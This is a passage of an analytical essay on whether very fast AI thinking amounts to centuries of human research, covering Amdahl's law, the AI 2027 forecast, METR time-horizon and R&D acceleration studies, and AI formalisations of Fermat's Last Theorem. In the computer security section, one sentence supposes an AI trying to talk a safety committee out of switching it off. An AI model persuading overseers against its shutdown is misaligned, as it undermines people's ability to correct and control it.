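That speed-up factor is 61,000 times the usual factor of one million. At the usual factor, the humans would have had about 8,200 years.

The story combines two claims, that the humans think faster than the aliens and that they learn more from each observation. Speed gives them ten years to study a frame before the next one arrives, but it doesn't add information to the frame. The humans also rely on experiments. They read a handful of the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the results than the aliens had, but the aliens still had to run those experiments at their own speed.

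Yudkowsky concedes that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. Each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. Suppose that theories with a total probability of q predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. A 1 rules out the second group, and a 0 rules out the first. On average, the bit therefore rules out

q × (1 − q) + (1 − q) × q = 2q(1 − q)

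If every theory definitely predicts either a 0 or a 1, observing that bit eliminates, on average, at most half of the probability spread across the theories. The average reaches half when 0 and 1 are equally likely. A surprising bit can rule out much more, but surprises are rare. If only one in a thousand equally likely theories predicts a 1, seeing a 1 eliminates 99.9% of the probability, but the average over both outcomes is only about 0.2%.

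This limit is very high. Thirty well-chosen bits can pick one theory out of a billion equally likely ones, and the first frame in the story has over four million. Yudkowsky is right that the limit need not be near what human scientists achieve, as people tend to assume when they hear that one exists. But a bit helps only if the remaining theories give it different probabilities, and a film can contain billions of bits that they all predict equally well.

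### Three frames of a falling apple

In the story, Yudkowsky also claims that in our own universe, an ideally rational superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He adds that it might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see how a blade of grass bends.

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, set out to test this. titotal grants that a superintelligence could infer that there are solid objects in three-dimensional space from two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, and that the apple's speed changes from a third. But the gains shrink quickly, and by the twenty-first frame there is little left to learn about how apples fall.

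The main difficulty is that watching apples fall doesn't reveal that masses attract each other, because two apples falling side by side don't visibly move towards each other. By Newton's law, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart would each drift about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is about a tenth of that, which is too small but supports the same conclusion.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than this attraction does. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction in the 1790s, he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts.

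The superintelligence also can't use webcam footage to distinguish gravity from simpler explanations of the apple's fall. The ground might pull on everything with the same force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the superintelligence has to assume an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton was even harder to observe. Mercury's orbit turns about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and starlight bends by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the sun.

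titotal ends by revealing that the apple and the grass in the article's pictures are computer graphics. The programs that drew them contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so nobody could have deduced either theory from them.

Readers made several good objections. One was that Yudkowsky had said only that a superintelligence would consider general relativity as one hypothesis, not that it would know the theory was true. Another was that to a mind fluent in the mathematics of curved space, Einstein's theory might look no more complicated than Newton's. Others thought the light on the apple was more informative than its fall, because shadows and reflections could lead to the laws of electromagnetism, and Einstein had reached relativity by thinking about those laws. titotal agreed that Einstein's theory was the simplest that fitted everything physicists knew by 1915, but answered that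 three pictures contain almost none of that knowledge.

The spaceship helps Yudkowsky too. Einstein's own route to general relativity began with the thought that a person in a closed, accelerating room couldn't tell the acceleration from gravity. A superintelligence might well think of the same idea after one look at an apple. The dispute is then about how much the idea is worth before anyone tests it, and the theory of probability gives an exact answer. For two theories A and B,

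odds of A over B after seeing the data = odds before × (chance of the data if A is true ÷ chance of the data if B is true)

If both theories predict the same pictures, the likelihood ratio equals one, and seeing the pictures doesn't change the odds between the theories. Longer thinking can add theories to the list, show which are simpler, and find predictions on which they differ, but testing those predictions requires observation.

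In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) suggests a fairer version of the apple problem, which is to measure AI progress by how quickly an AI that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. The AI would know Newton's theory and much astronomy. It might well write down Einstein's equations, but it would have no measurements precise enough to show that they were better than Newton's theory, because astronomers didn't notice that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions until the nineteenth century.

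A real superintelligence would start with far more data than three pictures or the books of 1700, as titotal acknowledges. This greatly weakens Kelly's case on questions that existing data can answer, though nobody knows how many such questions there are.

### How waiting limits speed

When a problem does need new observations, Amdahl's law shows how much a faster thinker gains. Computer engineers use it to work out how much a program speeds up when only part of it runs faster:

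overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the work that faster thinking speeds up, and s is how many times faster the thinking becomes. Suppose that a tenth of a project consists of waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster finishes the project

1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 1,000,000) ≈ 10 times sooner

A ten-year project would still take a year, and the machine would spend nearly all of that year waiting. A machine that thought only a thousand times faster would finish about three days later.

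| Share of the project spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

For a year-long project to finish even half a million times sooner, it could include no more than about 32 seconds of waiting.

The law assumes that the amount of waiting stays the same, but defenders of the comparison deny that it would. *Think Twice* suggests that a better mind might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one learns from a thousand. If that cut the waiting by a factor of 100, the limit in the example would rise from ten to a thousand. But this saving requires better thinking. A mind that was only faster would choose the same thousand experiments and wait for all of them.

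Running experiments at the same time also helps. *Think Twice* describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 chemical compounds at once, using 23 nanolitres of each. If a thousand cell cultures take six weeks each, growing them one after another would take 115 years, while growing them together would take six weeks. The laboratory can't finish sooner unless the cells grow faster. It also has to choose all thousand experiments in advance, which is impossible if each result determines what to try next. Ten rounds of a hundred cultures, each planned from the results of the last, would take over a year.

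The third reply is that once scientists have confirmed the rules a system follows, a computer can simulate it faster than it runs in nature. *Think Twice* compares this to bridge design, where engineers calculate the loads to check that a bridge will stand before they build it. Biology is much harder to simulate, because nobody yet knows all the rules or has the computing power to apply them to a whole cell. A fast mind would also have to wait for its simulations to run.

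The final test of a treatment against ageing may be the slowest step in developing it. *Think Twice* argues that a cure may not require a complete understanding of the cell, since it might be enough to repair damage faster than it builds up. That could make many experiments unnecessary. But learning directly whether a treatment adds thirty years to human life takes decades. Researchers could instead rely on a quicker sign, such as a change in the blood, but they would need long-term data to establish that the sign is reliable.

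In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a little extra intelligence achieves when everything else stays the same. He gave the example of an air force that has run out of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. He expected the outside world to limit a powerful AI heavily at first, and the AI to find ways around many of those limits later. He guessed that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. That is about a tenfold speed-up, even though he expects AI systems to be smarter than Nobel prize winners and to run much faster than people.

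### Waiting for a reply

A machine has to wait even when it only wants to ask a question. Sending a message to a distant computer and getting an answer might take 0.2 seconds. At a factor of a million, that is

0.2 seconds × 1,000,000 = 200,000 seconds ≈ 2.3 days

Better cables can't shorten this delay much, because light takes about 0.13 seconds to travel to the far side of the Earth and back, which is a day and a half for the machine. Two copies a hundred metres apart could exchange signals in under a subjective second. A very fast mind therefore has a strong reason to keep its parts and its collaborators close together, and to copy any data it needs before it starts thinking.

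### The dispute over AI research

AI research is a good test of premise 4 because it takes both thought and experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model with it to find out whether it works. This uses a lot of computing power, or compute, however quickly the researcher thought of the idea.

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves rapidly. The group first estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI or extra compute. It then divided each estimate by a multiplier for how much AI would speed up the work. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique from the same year, gives the median estimates. The last column here is a rough calculation that keeps the multiplier fixed during each step.

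| Step | Human researchers alone | Multiplier at the start | Resulting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 | 8 months |
| From there to a researcher vastly better than any human | 19 years | 25 | 9 months |
| From there to superintelligence in every field | 95 years | 250 | 5 months |

In the forecast, about 117 years of research shrink to less than two, and the finished superintelligence speeds up research by a factor of 2,000. By Amdahl's law, a 250-fold speedup is possible only if less than 0.4% of the work cannot be sped up, and a 2,000-fold speedup only if that share is below 0.05%. According to the critique, AI research also includes collecting data, designing tests and running safety checks, and AI is unlikely to speed up every part that much.

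The AI Futures Project had anticipated this objection. It argued that even if running experiments takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't speed that up at all, research could still go more than twice as fast if AI chooses much better experiments, because researchers would learn more from each one. According to the critique, a gain in one activity won't always make up for a delay in another, and choosing good experiments is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late.

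After a long exchange in the comments, the critic withdrew part of the argument. The forecast defines a "superhuman AI researcher" as a system that beats people at every part of the job, so once a system reaches that milestone, Amdahl's law can't limit it through tasks that only humans can do. The critic concluded that reaching the milestones might take longer than the forecast allowed, and still found multipliers in the hundreds hard to believe. Limited compute remained a problem either way.

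Defenders of large multipliers answered with a thought experiment about an AI company that has as much compute as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all of average ability, who think and write code 100 times more slowly than normal. They argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI. If slower and worse researchers would slow progress that much, then faster and better ones should speed it up by a similar amount.

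That conclusion depends on how thought and experiments combine. Suppose that thinking takes half of a project's time, waiting for experiments takes the other half, and neither can replace the other. Making the thinking 100 times slower then makes the project take about 50 times as long, but making it 100 times faster cuts the time by slightly less than half. So a company could lose far more from slow thinkers than it would gain from fast ones. The symmetry holds only if extra thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, for example by getting more out of each one.

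### What Anthropic's researchers gained

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) finally provided some evidence from inside a leading company. Over eleven weeks at Anthropic, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

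The evidence has serious gaps. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

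A doubling sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that it takes a far larger increase in researchers' productivity. She works for METR but had no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes as follows:

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. If software alone caused the doubling, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before.
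2. Better software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure is perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their gain at about twelvefold. Cotra stresses that a tenfold gain is different from having ten times as many staff. She compares it to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. This applies the comparison with years of human reflection to existing researchers, but doing ten days of work in one gives Anthropic only about two days' worth of progress at its former rate.

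How much more it could gain depends on the same assumption as in the slow company example. Under the square-root rule, ten times the thinking makes software improve 3.2 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives the same figure if 24% of the work can't go faster. Beyond ten times the thinking, the two rules' predictions quickly diverge.

| Speed-up of thought | Software progress by the square-root rule | Software progress by Amdahl's law |
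|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 4.2 |

Data from a company whose researchers are ten times as productive can't show which column is right for a machine that thinks a million times faster. There is some evidence against a rigid bottleneck at the current scale. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If they had been spending half their time on other work that each piece of code strictly required, the amount of code could at most have doubled. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, infers that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

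People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes it to mean that progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* forecast. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) He thinks a simple extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is more cautious. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but a company also uses compute to test ideas. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. In the model that Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

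labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

Doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour if research compute is fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. When Tadepalli accounts for this extra compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half. Some of the acceleration that seemed to come from faster thinking would then come from more experiments.

Patel draws the more dramatic conclusion from what happened in mathematics. AI systems are extremely persistent and good at connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, and Patel argues that most progress in AI comes from work of that kind. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because the main ideas were already known. The transformer is a modern counterpart of the Roman balloon, except that anyone with enough compute could have tested the idea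 at once.

Critics told Patel that AI research also depends on good data, which thinking can't produce. Patel answered with a study that compared the public training data and model designs of 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but most of the improvement in the data came from filtering it more carefully and generating artificial examples. Researchers can do both without collecting anything new, so thought can relieve some shortages of data, at least for training language models. But generating artificial examples of a cell's behaviour doesn't help a biologist who doesn't know how the cell behaves.

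### Problems that need little from outside

Mathematics is the clearest case of a field where progress depends almost entirely on thought. In the comments on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one reader imagines copying each of the world's thousand best mathematicians a billion times and running every copy at 1,000 times normal speed. The reader expects mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times as fast, and it is hard to see what would prevent this, because proofs don't require slow physical experiments and the copies can check one another's work at the same accelerated speed.

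Patel treats AI research as similar to mathematics because both have clear measures of success, but ideas in AI research can take much longer to check. Lean can confirm a very long proof within a day, while a full-scale test of a new training method may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Companies can try ideas on small models first, which is much quicker, but a method that works on a small model sometimes fails on a large one.

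Computer security is closer to mathematics than to medicine in this respect. A machine that has a copy of a program can search it for weaknesses and test attacks on it without alerting anyone. If each attempt takes a millisecond, a machine that thinks a million times faster than a person waits about 17 subjective minutes for each result. The same machine would have to wait for people to speak at human speed if it tried to talk a safety committee out of switching it off.

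## Measuring a mind by the human time its work would take

Premise 5 is that we can measure the ability of whoever does a piece of work by how long the work would take a human. This plainly fails when the work is all of one simple kind. In a second, a laptop can do multiplication that would take a person about 9,500 years with pencil and paper, but it doesn't have the abilities needed to organise a dinner party. The premise is more plausible when the work is varied and we compare the machine with experts.

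### Beating an expert who has an hour

Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) proposes a scale based on human working time for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. People usually ask whether a system is or isn't an AGI. Ngo instead calls a system a "t-AGI" if it outperforms most experts at most kinds of intellectual work when each expert has only time t for the job.

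A one-second AGI would beat experts at recognising objects in a picture if the experts had only a second to look. A one-hour AGI would beat them at taking exams and writing short articles, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or making a scientific discovery. The time limit applies to the people, and Ngo sets aside how long the machine runs and how many copies of it there are. In 2023 he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

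Ngo's scale more or less ends at a year. He expects a one-year AGI to beat people at basically everything, because people can almost always split a longer project into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. To describe anything more capable, he adds people instead of time. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t, and he typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. If he is right, being able to think for a thousand years in a row is little more useful than being able to think for one, and a superintelligence should be compared to a number of people rather than to years of reflection.

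The history of Fermat's Last Theorem is some evidence against his view. Andrew Wiles worked on it for about seven years, mostly alone, and then spent another year fixing a gap in the proof that a reviewer had found. He closed the gap with an approach he had tried earlier and dropped. A colleague who knew only about the gap might never have thought of that approach.

### How METR finds a time horizon

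METR measures something similar with real tasks and real people. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully half the time, measured in the hours a human expert would need. The horizon doesn't depend on how long the model itself takes. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a 12-hour task in twenty minutes or in a week.

METR finds the horizon in five steps:

1. It collects about 230 tasks, mostly in software and research, that take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
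2. It times experts on them and pays extra for speed or success. According to a review of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people failed if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.
3. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as √(2 × 8) = 4 hours long. When METR has no successful attempt to go on, a researcher estimates the time.
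4. It has each model try each task, typically eight times, and records whether each attempt passes.
5. It fits a curve to the results and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates the 50% point at about 12 hours and the 80% point at about 1 hour 10 minutes. These two points give a β of about 0.6 and determine the rest of the curve.

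| Human time for the task | Opus 4.6's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |

On this curve, a machine with a 12-hour horizon fails one in five tasks that take an expert little more than an hour, so the horizon doesn't mean it can reliably take over a day and a half of someone's work.

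The horizons have grown very quickly.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | about 17 hours |

Until early 2025, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. It then doubled nearly four times in the year to February 2026, though METR changed its tasks and method along the way, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

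METR warned that estimates above 16 hours, including the one for Mythos Preview, were unreliable. Its test suite has too few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already noted in January that the suite contained few tasks the newest models couldn't do. The shortage also affected earlier figures. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which most of 2025's progress occurred. Many of the longer ones were cybersecurity exercises, so a company could have raised its model's horizon by training it on those.

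### How far the assumptions move the figure

In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much the results depend on choices that other analysts might reasonably make differently. The results for Opus 4.6 changed the most, because it was closest to the end of the task suite.

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | about 12 hours |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
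| Correcting for errors in the human times | about 7 hours 40 minutes |
| Using only tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks, with the same correction | about 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd, because a model that never failed an easy task would be better than Opus 4.6 and yet have a shorter horizon. This happens because a few failures on very short tasks make the curve slope gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can stay high for longer and then drop steeply. The 80% point almost doubles, to over two hours, while the 50% point moves to a shorter task length.

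Leaving out the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's result mainly because it removes a few machine-learning problems from RE-Bench on which the model does exceptionally well. Opus 4.6 passed one of them every time, while Opus 4.5 had never passed it. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop just reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. Some of the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures for them, since the highest values in noisy data tend to be overestimates. This makes the best models' horizons look longer than they are, but METR stresses that the size of this effect is very uncertain.

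An error of a factor of two hardly affects the trend, because it amounts to one doubling. A bigger problem for the comparison with a thousand years is that METR has no task longer than 30 hours. A thousand working years is two million hours, about 67,000 times as long.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

In two projects from 2026, machines did in days work that would take people years. Both projects formalised an existing proof, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The first formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2.

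Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had a £1 million grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *Formalizing Fermat* (Buzzard, 2025) described this as a five-year project, then eight months old. The grant covered only part of the proof, because the plan was to rely on results known by the end of the 1980s. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents formalised the whole proof in 11 days, and five years is 166 times as long as that.

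Most of that factor probably comes from many agents working at once. Anthropic doesn't give an exact number of agents, but suppose there were 50. Together they ran for

50 × 11 days = 550 days

so one agent working through the same steps alone would have needed about a year and a half. That is only three times as fast as the five-year plan. With 24 agents the remaining factor would be about seven, and with 96 it would be less than two. The calculation is rough, since a single agent would have no one to coordinate with but might also lose its way. The five-year plan also involved more than one person.

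Other ways of comparing the two projects give very different answers. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or 2.4 billion words by Erdil's conversion. A fast typist would need 333 working years to type that many words, though a human team would never have written most of them. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that the tokens would have cost $300,000 at the list price of a similar model, about a quarter of Buzzard's grant. The machine's advantage is therefore about fourfold in money, 166-fold in calendar time and over 10,000-fold in typing time.

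The two projects also had somewhat different goals. Buzzard was formalising a more modern version of the proof and had promised to contribute to Mathlib, Lean's main library of checked mathematics, and to write a guide for human readers. Mathlib would not accept Claude's 13 million lines in their current form. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude's agents also had help from Buzzard's project and one other, from which they adapted 106 files.

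The same document shows how hard it is to estimate the time for such work, even for those doing it. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents' shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major step, a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in 1977. By mid-afternoon the estimate was between a few days and a week. The agents finished the step at about 9:40 that evening.

In November Anthropic reported a second run with a newer model and far more agents. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) describes how one lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof without a researcher directing them.

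| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Clock time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Tokens written | about 6 billion | about 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | about 1.9 million |

If the first run had 50 agents, the second used 20 times as many and finished in a ninth of the time. The second team also had a better model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra agents. Its agents averaged only 19 tokens a second each, far below the speed the model can reach, so they probably spent much of their time waiting for Lean or for one another. A single agent would have needed more than three years to run for as many hours as the thousand did in total.

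### Fifteen thousand pages in twenty-four days

The second project was larger. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the pieces from which all finite groups are built. About 100 mathematicians proved that their list of these pieces is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff and dozens of AI agents formalised the proof in 24 days.

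The best guide to how long people would have taken is the Feit–Thompson theorem, the first major step of the classification. Georges Gonthier's team needed more than six years to formalise it, according to Microsoft Research's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. The original proof has 255 pages. At the same rate per page, the whole classification would take

15,000 ÷ 255 × 6 years ≈ 350 years

Gonthier seems to have thought a larger project was out of reach. A mailing list member remembered a 2013 talk in which Gonthier compared the theorem to the lowest peak in a picture of the Alps. Chow (2021), in *Proof Assistants being seriously useful for everyday garden variety serious mathematical developments*, replied that it mattered whether the higher peaks stood for the classification or for serious mathematics in general.

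The human figure in "350 years in 24 days" is rough, though the phrase sounds much like "a thousand years in a day". Gonthier's team spent part of its six years building tools and basic theory that later work could reuse. More people could also have joined in. A hundred such teams, if they could divide the work evenly, would finish in three and a half years. The machines also divided the work. If there were 50 agents, their 24 days add up to 3.3 years of running time, so one agent working alone would have been about 100 times as fast as one human team, rather than 5,000 times as fast.

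These human years mostly measure how much work there was. Mathematicians had already supplied the main ideas, and Buzzard wrote that the Fermat formalisation "adds nothing" to the mathematics. The classification required more than translation, though. Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where the proof had to depart from the published record, and the work produced a new result about groups.

### Long tasks and hard tasks

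One objection to measuring ability in hours is that a long task may just be many short ones. Copying a telephone directory takes weeks, but anyone who can copy one line can do it. The Fermat proof consists of 29,511 theorems, most of them far easier to prove than the whole.

METR's data allow a partial test. Suppose that a model has the same chance of going wrong in every hour's worth of human work, as the philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025. Its chance of success on a task of length t would then be

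(1/2)^(t ÷ h)

and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as its horizon. For Opus 4.6, that would be 3.9 hours, but the figure on METR's curve is 1 hour 10 minutes. Some short tasks must therefore be hard for the model and some long ones easy. Much of the gap comes from its occasional failures on the very shortest tasks. If we count those as successes, the prediction is 2.9 hours and the result is a little over two. On these tasks, length is a fair guide to difficulty but not an exact one, and METR itself calls human time a very imperfect proxy for what models find difficult.

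Defenders of the scale can also say that length itself makes a task harder. Ngo thinks staying coherent over time is very hard for both people and machines. Claude's first attempts at the Fermat proof failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University laboratory, helped build. It links every statement to the smaller ones it depends on, so an agent can find something to work on without understanding the whole project.

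The platform removed most of the difficulty of keeping track of the work, without making the model any better at mathematics. That put a five-year task within reach of agents that could not have managed it before. The time a task would take one person working alone can therefore be a poor guide to how capable a well-organised team of machines has to be.

### Work that nobody has finished

In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that it did not know how to think about systems that can do tasks that would take a person centuries. One reason is that nobody can time such a task. The Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years without a human proof, so 167 years is only a lower limit on how long people would have needed. They might have found a proof the following year, or never.

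A milder form of the same problem affects METR's scale, because METR averages only the successful attempts. Suppose ten experts try a task, nine run out of time after eight hours, and one finishes in three. METR would record this as a three-hour task, although most experts couldn't do it in eight. In such cases, human time understates the ability of a model that solves the task.

Elo ratings can rank chess players beyond the human range without timing anyone. Chess programs have ratings far above the world champion's because they play one another. The scale has no upper end, but it doesn't convert into human years. If a program beats the world champion every time, its strength can't be expressed in hours of the champion's thought unless someone finds out how much extra time the champion would need to match it.

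### Whose hours

The human time for a task also depends on who does it. In one METR comparison, paid contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for every task, a 12-hour horizon based on contractors would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours based on maintainers. Ngo's scale uses experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so their times would be a poor measure of the work.

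"A thousand years of human reflection" doesn't specify which human, and for original ideas the choice can make an unlimited difference. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first thoughts on gravity to general relativity. If Hal Finney was right that an average person would never come up with the theory, it can't be measured in years of an average person's time.

### From timed tasks to paid work

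METR's tasks have clear instructions and are mostly scored automatically, unlike much paid work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, uses real freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. An agent succeeds if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as the paid professional's. Half of the projects had taken the professionals more than 11.5 hours.

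If human hours measured ability in general, METR's curve should roughly predict the results. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, and its curve implies about a one in five chance of success on tasks that take humans 11.5 hours. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects, and the best agent at the time completed 2.5%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months suggests that the models of 2025 lacked skills that later ones could acquire, such as working with video or checking a finished drawing. In 2025, a time horizon measured on software tasks was a poor guide to other work, and it overstated GPT-5's chances by a factor of about ten.

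### One number for many abilities

Kevin Kelly, the critic of "thinkism", objects more generally in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. His example is a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns. A person without notes couldn't match that in any length of time, so by the logic of premise 5 the squirrel's ability would exceed any number of human years.

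METR's own results partly support him. In 2025 it compared horizons across fields and found that they were an hour or more on many reasoning and coding tests, but about two minutes on tests of operating a computer through its screen. The horizon that applies to a machine therefore depends on the task it is used for.

Someone who believes in superintelligence can accept all of this. A mind that is better than another on every dimension is better overall, and showing this doesn't require a common unit. A superintelligence comes close to this by definition. Abilities also tend to go together, at least in people, who usually do well on one kind of mental test if they do well on others. Kelly's objection is much more damaging to the figure of a thousand years, because adding up different abilities in one unit requires deciding how much of one is equal to a given amount of another, and no amount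 of human time would equal a squirrel's memory.

### Measures that leave human time out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter avoided human time altogether in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Theirs is the measure, running from zero to one, that Hutter uses when he considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. For an agent π, it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments therefore get the most weight. A ten-bit program gives a weight of 1/1,024, and a twenty-bit program gives about one in a million.

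Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find K in every case, and the weights depend on the programming language. The formula also ignores computing time, which matters more for the comparison with human reflection. An agent that takes a million years over each move scores the same as one that makes the same moves in a second. Dennett's machine of beer cans and string would score the same as a fast machine running the same program, and a speed superintelligence that ran a human mind's program a million times faster would count as exactly as intelligent as the human.

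In *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010), José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test to take time into account and to work for any subject, fast or slow. An examiner can stop the test at any moment and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. It begins with very simple environments and very little time. The environments get harder when the subject does well and easier when it does badly, while the time allowed gradually increases. Each exercise has a clock-time limit, so a faster subject can earn a higher score.

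They also changed the measure of an environment's complexity by adding the logarithm of the program's running time to the program's length. A program that runs a million times longer counts as only about 20 bits more complex.

In 2011 Insa-Cabrera, Dowe, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic program that learns from rewards by trial and error. The program scored about as well as the people, though it could do almost nothing else that they could. Either the exercises were too simple to reveal the difference, or the theory leaves out much of what people mean by intelligence.

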